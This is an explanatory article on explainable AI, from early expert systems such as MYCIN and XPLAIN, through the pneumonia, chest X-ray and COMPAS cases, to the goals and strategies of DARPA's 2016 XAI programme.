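# Explainable AI: why explanations are needed and what DARPA's programme aimed to achieve

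## How early AI systems explained themselves, and the terms used since

Explainable artificial intelligence, usually shortened to XAI, is the effort to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who use the systems or are subject to their decisions. Its best-known project is a research programme of the same name, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, announced in 2016 and ran from 2017 to 2021. The problem dates back at least to the early 1970s, when engineers were already building programs that could explain their advice. They soon found that a program could describe its steps accurately without helping its user understand the advice.

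### Hand-written rules and trained models

A bank might want a computer to decide on loan applications. One way is to have an experienced loan officer write the rules, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of yearly income or who has missed two payments in the past year. The program applies the rules, and anyone who wants to know why an applicant was refused can look up which rule applied.

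The other way is machine learning. The bank collects records of past loans, each showing the borrower's details and whether the loan was repaid. A model is a formula, *f*(*x*; *θ*), with adjustable numbers called parameters. Here *x* stands for an applicant's details, *θ* for the parameters, and the result is, for example, an estimated probability of repayment. Training searches for values of *θ* that bring the results as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. For a neural network, the computer works out which small change in the parameters would lower the average error over the examples, makes that change, and repeats the step many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule about debt, so any effect it has on the result comes only from how the final parameter values combine.

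A small formula of this kind is still readable. If the model multiplies income, debts and missed payments each by a weight and adds the results, the weights show how much each factor counts. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and no single one would mean anything to a loan officer.

### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

The first programs with serious explanation facilities were expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules and apply it to cases. The usual example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on as LISP code. The group then noticed that an English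 version would help justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis later replaced the command with WHY and added another, HOW.

Each MYCIN rule had premises, a conclusion and a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the premises supported the conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe a library of 60 building blocks that made up all the experts' rules. Each block had a template, which the program filled in to translate a rule into English. MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that concluded something about identity and checked their premises. If a premise was unsettled, it became a new goal, which the program pursued through further rules or by asking the physician. The program kept a record called the history tree, which listed every goal, the rules tried under it, and why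 any of them had failed.

Two invented rules in MYCIN's style (the medicine is make-believe) show what the commands did with that record:

- Rule 1: if the bacterium is rod-shaped, and the patient caught the infection outside hospital, then the bacterium belongs to group A (certainty 0.8).
- Rule 2: if the bacterium belongs to group A, and the sample came from blood, then the bacterium is species S (certainty 0.7).

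Suppose the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The screen shows that the answer will help determine the bacterium's group, that the rod shape is already established, and that, if the infection began outside hospital, Rule 1 gives group A with certainty 0.8. Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree and shows that Rule 2 uses the group to determine the species. Typing HOW moves down the tree. If the doctor asks how the program established the rod shape, the printout gives an earlier rule or records that the doctor supplied the fact in answer to question 4.

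These printouts had to match what the program had done, because they came from the same rules and record as the advice. Later systems did not guarantee this match.

### What the traces left out

WHY had a narrow meaning. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) gives its internal translation as two questions: in what rule does this goal appear, and what does that rule conclude about? Clancey found this too limited when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule base leaves out this reason because the program prescribes correctly without it, so a student who keeps typing WHY is shown one goal after another but never the effect on teeth.

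The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to understand. A rule's author might deliberately have put "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", but the program did not record why. In other places there was no plan, though a student would look for medical reasoning behind the order. In Clancey's example, MYCIN asks about alcoholism before steroids only because it tried rules in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule was number 535 while the steroids rule was number 543.

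William Swartout ran into the same problem at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program for setting doses of a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) reproduces a trace in which the program moves a thyroid condition between several internal lists and sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps are bookkeeping. A doctor would want to know that the program is about to cut the dose and why, but the trace barely hints at the cut and omits the reason. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can bake a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

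The evidence from the period on how much this bothered users is only suggestive. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud as they occurred to them. One asked why the program proposed a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that surgery was coming up and can make a patient more sensitive to the drug. He calls the trials informal and did not formally analyse the transcripts. The MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians, and *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey covered what physicians said they wanted, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have changed how they treated patients.

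It is also unclear how much explanation is enough. Clancey points out that one can always expand a causal explanation, and that the tetracycline example soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people stop well before that, at discoloured teeth, because they already know that nobody wants them. He also found that physicians very often could not say why a rule they believed and followed was correct.

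### Swartout's explainable expert systems

One way to avoid losing the reasons behind a program is to record them as the program is written. Swartout (1983) did this in *XPLAIN* by having a second program write the advisor. This automatic programmer drew on two stores of knowledge. The domain model held medical facts, such as that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make the heart's pace-setting less stable. The domain principles held general know-how, such as giving less of the drug when a patient has a finding that adds to a danger the drug also brings.

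The automatic programmer searched the model for findings that fitted the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a dose-reducing step for each. It also recorded a tree linking every step to the principle and the facts behind it. When a physician asked why the new advisor needed the potassium level, it printed an explanation that low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's pace-setting, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation (a dangerous heart rhythm), so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. The old advisor had answered the same kind of question about calcium by listing its goals: begin therapy, check sensitivities, check sensitivity due to calcium.

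Swartout attributes the improvement to the record, since the routines that produced the sentences had hardly changed. Someone had to set out the facts and principles first, and he had done so for major portions of one program about one drug.

The work grew into a general framework, the Explainable Expert Systems project, which Swartout, Paris and Moore describe in *Explanations in knowledge systems* (1991). It covered justifications, general problem-solving strategies and the meaning of the system's terms. XPLAIN had not addressed the meaning of terms, although one user in 1979 had been unsure whether "stable" kidney function also had to be normal. DARPA funded the project under its Strategic Computing Initiative, some 25 years before it announced a programme called XAI.

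The term "explainable artificial intelligence" appears in work on military training. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, observed that users of simulations and computer games found it increasingly hard to understand what the simulated characters were doing. They drew on medical expert systems and described an explanation facility in Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training system. The facility answered a fixed set of questions about a simulated soldier's behaviour, using a log of that behaviour.

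### Why the problem came back

By then the field was moving away from hand-written rules. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the announcement that opened the programme, explains that rule-based systems cost too much to build and broke down in the complexity of the real world. Machine learning succeeded, with models that form their own internal representations. A support vector machine separates cases with a boundary, often in a mathematical space with far more dimensions than the original data. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the examples. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and training determines what each layer responds to.

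One can still produce a trace of such a model, but it is a list of multiplications and additions, and translating it into English helps nobody. Swartout's remedy fails too, because it depended on capturing a designer's reasons for each step. Training, not a designer, sets each parameter's value, and it does so to lower the error.

DARPA's announcement describes the older systems' traces as the basis for explanation, which is rather generous. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), add that those explanations fell short of what users needed to understand. Machine learning therefore removed the readable steps before the field had worked out how to give reasons for them.

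### The terms, with one refused loan

The bank in the earlier example refuses an applicant who earns 30,000 a year, owes 15,000 and has never missed a payment.

If the bank uses the two rules from the beginning, the reason for refusal is clear: her debts are 50 per cent of her income and the limit is 40. Such a model is *interpretable*, meaning that it is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. Interpretable models need not be written by hand, because some training methods produce short rule lists. If the bank uses a large neural network, or buys a score from a company that keeps its formula secret, the model is *opaque*, or a "black box". Many people assume that the most accurate models must be the hardest to understand, so a bank has to give up some accuracy for interpretability, or the reverse. Researchers disagree about whether this *accuracy–interpretability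 trade-off* exists.

If its model is opaque, the bank can still look for a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. The method might resubmit the application with altered figures and find that the model approves it once the applicant's debts fall to 11,000. It might fit a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the opaque one, either for applicants similar to her or for all applicants. For images, the common form is a *saliency map*, an overlay that marks the parts of the picture that most affected the output.

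A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, such as "The model refused her application because of her debts". A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general, such as "Across all applicants, missed payments count most and debts come second". Neither follows from the other. Her neighbour, for example, who has five missed payments, might clear every debt and still be refused.

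*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. Suppose the bank's letter blames the applicant's debts, but the network's output depended on her postcode. The letter is false, yet persuasive, because both she and the loan officer will find it sensible. A complete printout of the parameters would be faithful but would persuade no one. Early researchers already knew that an explanation could be persuasive without being faithful. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this story, but it was still a good way to remember the sign. Swartout saw a similar danger in explanations that a programmer writes in advance, because somebody can change the code without updating the text. MYCIN's traces avoided this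 problem because they recorded the rules the program had used. A post hoc method is separate from the model it describes, so its faithfulness has to be tested.

DARPA uses *end user* to mean the person who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations, as opposed to its developer. At the bank, this is the loan officer. Her *mental model* is her picture of how the system works, which she uses to predict what it will do. She shows *appropriate reliance* if she follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may well make her trust the system more whether it is right or wrong.

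Researchers disagree about what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean, and some use them interchangeably. Gunning and Aha report that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. In the DARPA announcement, interpretable models are one of three routes to explainability, so the two-rule list counts as explainable AI. Other researchers keep "interpretable" for models that a person can follow directly and "explainable" for opaque models with a post hoc explanation attached. Authors who recommend interpretable models over explainable ones usually have this distinction in mind, and they object to post hoc explanations, not to giving people reasons.

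## Why high-stakes decisions created a demand for explanations

The demand for explanations comes mainly from decisions where a wrong output can harm people's health or take away their liberty. In a well-known early example, researchers studying pneumonia patients in the 1990s rejected their most accurate model because they could not interpret it.

### The pneumonia study

The study, which involved several institutions, tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Patients at high risk of dying need hospital care, while those at low risk can take antibiotics at home, which costs less and is safer because a hospital stay carries its own dangers. The models therefore had to estimate each patient's probability of death.

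*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts what happened and reanalyses one of the data sets. That data set covers 14,199 adults, of whom 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died, and lists 46 facts about each person, from age and heart rate to blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

Their measure of accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On another of the study's data sets, a neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of the facts, reached 0.77. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the network's lead was about 0.02.

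The researchers also tried a program that derived readable rules from the records. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the other patients.

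A hospital that used this pattern to decide admissions would send asthmatics home, away from the treatment that had kept them alive. In symbols, training estimated

*P*(death | patient's details, the care hospitals actually gave),

whereas the decision needed

*P*(death | patient's details, treatment at home).

These two numbers differ greatly for asthmatics, and the records contain little evidence about the one the hospital needs, because hospitals had rarely sent such patients home.

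Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural network had learned the same pattern, though nobody could inspect it to check. They knew they could repair this by dropping the asthma field or retraining without the asthmatic patients, among other ways, but they rejected the network because they couldn't find out what else was wrong with it. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as low risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

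Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model that people can still read, which they call a GA2M. If *p* is the probability of death, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *β*₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one fact, such as the risk added at each age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model has 56 of these terms, which are added together. A total of −2.2 means a 10 per cent chance of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that total to at least −1.2 and the probability to at least 1/(1 + *e*^1.2), or about 23 per cent.

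The asthma effect appeared again as a graph showing lower risk for asthmatics. A doctor can delete or redraw that graph without changing the others. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody in the original study had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

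| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost (a combination of many small models) | 0.8493 |
| GAM (single curves only) | 0.8542 |
| GA2M (curves and pairs) | 0.8576 |

The comparison does not include the neural network. If its earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression held, it would score about 0.86, roughly the same as the GA2M.

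None of these figures would have revealed the problem with asthma. The test patients came from the same data set as the training patients and had received the same kind of care, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk predicted their survival correctly and scored higher.

### An X-ray model that could recognise the hospital

The asthma pattern was a fact about patients, but an image model can also pick up facts about the equipment. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type for images, to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with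 roughly 1 per cent at the other two.

A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower on each hospital alone (0.805 for Mount Sinai, 0.733 for NIH) than on the two combined. This suggests that the network could tell the hospitals apart and was not relying only on the lungs, because ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would score 0.861 on the combined set.

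A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps, a kind of saliency map, highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia networks used this cue, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5 per cent at both, the network scored 0.739 on images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana's. The cue raised the network's score in the usual test but lowered it on images from elsewhere. The Indiana figures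 are uncertain because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the hospitals may also have differed in ways that Zech and colleagues could not check.

### COMPAS and the case of Eric Loomis

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is opaque because its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), treats the formula as a trade secret. The company sells the program to criminal justice agencies in the United States. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions answered by the defendant or from criminal records.

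The non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016). It counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The table gives its results for black and white defendants. The last row is calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
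|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with no new arrest | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |

ProPublica stressed the first two rows and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. The company's reply, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, maintains that the scales are equally accurate for both groups, and the last row fits that claim fairly well. Both sides counted the same 805 and 349 people but divided by different totals. In these data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest, and when the rates differ like this, no imperfect score can equalise all three rows. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*,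 later reported a problem in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

The reporters could measure the disparity without seeing the formula, but they couldn't explain what caused it. ProPublica pointed out in its main article that neither defendants nor the public could see what might be driving the disparity. Northpointe told the reporters only the basics of the formula, which included education and employment as factors.

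The defendant in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016, faced the same difficulty. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report to the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, with a warning that risk scores are not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

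Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a score without knowing how COMPAS weighed the factors. The court agreed that he had this right but ruled that it had not been violated, because he had seen the scores and could dispute them with other evidence. He could also check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the number of his previous arrests (12). The court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

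They did restrict the tool's use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must cite other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

The court was telling judges how to weigh a score that it did not understand. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, called this a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The two sides did not even agree on how the program used gender. Loomis said it treated gender as a cause of crime, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of gender anyway,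 saying it made the scores more accurate.

Critics argue, for example in the law-journal article *Algorithmic Injustice*, that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. On 26 June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

### Goals that are hard to write down

People use many models without asking for explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They argue that explanations are unnecessary if mistakes have minor consequences, or if engineers have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that everyone trusts the system despite its flaws.

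They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. A computer can only optimise what someone has written down, and that often leaves out part of what people want. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be, whereas they can't calculate the error caused by something they forgot to include.

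Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several ways this can happen. A designer may have to train on a stand-in for the real goal, as the pneumonia researchers did when they used deaths under existing care in place of deaths at home. Fairness may be too abstract to express fully in a formula, and even precise goals may conflict, as the rows of the COMPAS table show. For complex tasks, nobody can list in advance every situation where the system might fail. Scientists also can't say in advance exactly what would count as knowledge.

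An explanation lets people see such a gap, but only if they know enough to recognise it. The asthma rule alarmed the researchers because it contradicted what doctors already knew. If the program had produced an equally false rule that sounded sensible, they might well have left it in.

### Different reasons for wanting an explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, even though researchers used it as if it were a mathematical term. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he urged them to find out what each group demanding interpretability wants, and which of those demands current methods can meet. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still calls the formal conditions that make a model interpretable an open question. It states the problem relative to a particular audience, which seems right, since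 a statistician can follow models that would baffle a patient.

Someone looking for errors before a model goes into use needs a faithful global explanation. Explanations of predictions for single patients might not reveal the asthma effect until the model assessed someone with asthma. The GA2M's graphs also exposed faults in the data. The curve for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and Caruana and colleagues then found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever prepared the records had apparently entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

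A defendant who wants to contest a decision needs a local explanation that sets out which facts about him the program used, how much each one counted, and what change would have altered the result. Graphs about everybody are of little use to him. Loomis had some of the facts but not their weights, so he could have shown that an arrest count was wrong, but not how far correcting it would lower his score. The explanation must also be faithful, because it is pointless to appeal against reasons that played no part in the score.

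To hold someone responsible for a decision, a court needs to know more than how the model calculated its result. It also has to know who chose the tool, what its makers designed it for, whether anyone had tested it on similar people, and how heavily the official relied on it. Most of that information is in documents and in the official's own reasons. Abrahamson wanted judges to record the strengths and weaknesses of any risk tool they considered, so that an appeal court would have something to review. Legislators were also moving towards requiring explanations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expected a European "right to explanation" to apply from 2018.

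Researchers who want to learn from a model also need a global explanation, but they must treat what they find as a hypothesis. In the GA2M, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they warn that such details may also be accidents of the data. The asthma graph gives a false picture of the disease, but it suggests that intensive care saved asthmatics' lives.

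End users have to decide whether to follow a model's advice. A doctor at a bedside or a soldier in the field may have only a minute, so a short local explanation suits them better than 56 graphs. It should help them notice when a case is unlike those the model handles well. They also need to know how well the model did in tests, and on whom. A radiologist in Indiana would have wanted to know that the X-ray network's AUC of 0.931 was measured on patients from two other hospitals, which a heat map of one patient's chest could not show.

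### Whether testing can replace explanation

Doctors often prescribe drugs even though nobody knows how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that the same reasoning applies to opaque AI models, and that hospitals should care more about proven accuracy than about explanations. If a readable model is less accurate, insisting on it could harm patients.

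The X-ray study gives London's view some support. Zech and colleagues uncovered the problem mainly through testing, and they describe heat maps as inexact. As a remedy, they recommend more testing, at a variety of hospitals and in real use.

Caruana (2017) took the opposite view in a conference talk. He argued that even a model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 on test data would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma rule supports his view, because no test score would have revealed it.

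London's argument still holds, because predicting outcomes in old records is not much like a drug trial. In a trial, the model would influence real admissions and researchers would count the deaths. That would probably reveal the asthma error, but only after asthmatics had come to harm. The pneumonia researchers were planning a clinical trial, and they thought the neural network too risky to include. Drugs go through laboratory and animal tests before patients receive them, and for the pneumonia models, reading the rules was a similar check.

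Testing a network at many hospitals can also fail to reveal that it relies on a cue present at all of them. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well wherever doctors use such tubes but miss emergency patients who have not yet had one inserted. A trial in an emergency department would reveal the mistake, but a heat map centred on the tube might reveal it sooner and at much less cost.

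There was little evidence that COMPAS was reliable. A New York study cited by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, at 71 per cent, but Wisconsin had not completed its own study. ProPublica found that when only one of two defendants went on to reoffend, the risk category ranked the pair correctly about 64 per cent of the time. Abrahamson also cites research in which four simple facts, such as age and number of prior arrests, predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

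Better validation would have helped Wisconsin decide whether to use the tool, but it would have done less for Loomis, who was disputing his own score. A tool can be right about most people and still be wrong about one, and Loomis had no way to check whether it was wrong about him.

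## What DARPA set out to achieve in 2016

On 10 August 2016, DARPA published the call for proposals that opened the XAI programme, and the next day its manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to possible bidders. According to XAITK, the website for the programme's software, the plan dates to 2015. DARPA wanted new or modified machine-learning techniques that, combined with good ways of presenting explanations, would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

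The word "appropriately" in DARPA's wording means that an explanation also succeeds if it leads someone to stop relying on a bad system. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, a news report from the same week, instead presented the problem as people not making full use of AI until they trust it, which suggests that more trust is always better.

### The intended user and six questions

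DARPA's call gives two examples of the end user, the person who depends on a system's output: an intelligence analyst and an operator who tests autonomous systems. An early version of the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "future warfighters".

When bidders asked about the user, DARPA replied in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that this person is an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. Developers did not have to adapt explanations to what a particular user knew, and the final tests would use people with average expertise in the subject.

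DARPA's slides list six questions that such a user might ask an AI system:

- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you choose another option?
- In which cases do you get it right?
- In which cases do you get it wrong?
- When should I rely on you?
- How do I correct an error?

The first two questions need local explanations. MYCIN's commands partly answered the first, but answering the second requires a comparison. If a system labels a video clip "loading" and points to two trucks, an analyst may still wonder why the label isn't "parking", which would also involve trucks. The next three questions are about behaviour across many cases, so they need global explanations. Ordinary testing could partly answer them, because a table of error rates for different kinds of case also shows when a system fails.

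The slides pair each question with what the user should be able to say if the programme succeeds. "Why did you do that?" is paired with "I understand why", and the next four questions are answered just as directly. "How do I correct an error?" is paired with "I know why you erred", which is a more modest goal. An analyst may learn that a system mistakes forklifts for trucks and still be unable to correct the mistake. In the call, DARPA warned that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

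### Three research problems

DARPA divided the work into three problems: how to produce more explainable models, how to design the explanation interface, and what people need psychologically for an explanation to be effective. Each development team had to address the first two together, while a separate team worked on the third.

DARPA grouped the first two because it expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. It gave both fields equal weight when judging proposals, and each team needed a lead researcher or group from each field.

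The call cites a 2015 project by Kulesza, Burnett, Wong and Stumpf as an example of a good interface. They worked out principles of explanation, built a prototype from them and tested it on people. Their system explained a naive Bayes text classifier, a very simple model that adds up the evidence from each word in a document. DARPA wanted the same process for much more complex models. It also wanted users to be able to ask follow-up questions and "drill down" into an explanation, although it told bidders that a single explanation would do if it was good enough. DARPA expected systems to show how uncertain they were.

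The psychology team first had to summarise existing theories of explanation for the developers and the evaluator. It then had to turn those theories into a computational model that would predict how effective an explanation would be. If the model worked, developers could discard poor explanations before testing them on people.

### Three ways to make a model explainable

The call gives three strategies for the models themselves as examples. Bidders could combine them or propose something else.

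*Deep explanation* keeps the neural network but changes how engineers build or train it. They might choose different training data, rearrange the layers, or change the quantity that training minimises, so that parts of the network respond to things people can name. They might also train a second network to write the explanation. One such explanation, in a DARPA progress update from November 2017, identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its head. According to the call, the second network could write explanations without anyone identifying which features the first network had used.

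The second strategy, *interpretable models*, replaces the network with a more structured model. One of DARPA's examples is the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules that a program learns from data. Other examples are models of cause and effect, and grammars that break an activity into parts, as a sentence breaks into phrases. DARPA considered these techniques worth funding even if they performed less well.

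*Model induction* treats any existing model as a black box. A program feeds it inputs, observes the outputs and fits a surrogate model, as in the loan example. The call cites a 2016 method of this kind by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, which works with almost any model. DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations. The word is odd here because rationalising a decision usually means finding respectable reasons for it afterwards.

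The strategies differ in how much they risk accuracy. Replacing a network with a rule list may make the predictions worse. Model induction can't, because it leaves the original model unchanged and explains it with a surrogate, a second model that approximates the first. Because the surrogate is only an approximation, the explanation may be wrong even when the prediction is right.

### The chart of accuracy against explainability

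DARPA's call described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. A chart of this tension appears in the next day's slides, but not in the call.

The chart shows prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Its fifteen labels name techniques or families of techniques. Deep learning is near the top left, so it is accurate but hard to explain, while decision trees are lower and further right. Others, such as random forests, lie in between. Overall, the labels appear to slope downwards from left to right.

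DARPA labelled the explainability axis "notional", meaning that the positions illustrate an idea rather than report measurements. The chart names no data set or task, and its axes have no numbers. DARPA could hardly have supplied them, because it regarded measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research problem in itself. The call's reference list omits the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, published the year before, in which the readable GA2M scored at least as well as the opaque models it was compared with.

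Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in 2019 and again called it notional, though the vertical axis was by then labelled "learning performance". Turek kept the word "notional" in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later set of DARPA slides, and dated the techniques "circa 2016".

DARPA planned to fund a variety of techniques to give future developers "a range of design options" for balancing accuracy and explainability, but it did not promise to abolish the trade-off between them. One developer might accept a small loss of accuracy for a model that a doctor can read, while another might keep the most accurate network and settle for an approximate explanation. The slides also include a more ambitious aim, to make models more explainable "while maintaining a high level of learning performance". A team could lose some accuracy and still claim success under this wording, because performance only had to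 remain high.

### An analyst with video and an operator with a drone

DARPA chose two areas for testing, which it called data analytics and autonomy. Each pairs a common type of machine learning with a military task.

In data analytics, the system learns from labelled examples to classify events in video and other data. In an example from DARPA's slides, it identifies two trucks "performing a loading activity". It recommends the event to an analyst with an explanation, and the analyst decides whether to report it, investigate further or discard it as a false alarm. DARPA preferred problems that combined video with other kinds of data and needed explanations that were not obvious from the video alone. The analyst also has to notice model drift, when results get worse because the world no longer resembles the training data.

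To illustrate appropriate trust, suppose the system flags 100 clips and 30 of them really show trucks loading. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 50 clips, of which 20 are real. With one kind of explanation, he accepts 80, of which 24 are real. He trusts the system more, but only 30 per cent of the clips he accepts are real, no better than picking at random. With a second kind, the kind DARPA's goal requires, he accepts 35, of which 28 are real. He trusts the system less than he did without explanations, but he finds more real events and wastes far less time.

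In autonomy, the operator is directing a drone, and the system learns by reinforcement learning. It tries out actions in a simulator, gets a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its parameters to increase the total. The result is a policy, *π*, which gives an action *a* = *π*(*s*) for each situation *s*. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

*E*[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ],

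where *r*₁ is the reward after the first action and *r*ₜ the reward after the last.

Suppose a drone has learned to search a river valley, and on one flight it turns back before the final stretch. It does so because flights that turned back in similar situations earned a higher total reward during training, not because anyone wrote a rule. In what the slides call an after-action review, the operator might learn from the explanation that a headwind would have left too little battery for the return. DARPA was interested in high-level decisions like this one, and much less in low-level motor control such as setting the speed of each rotor.

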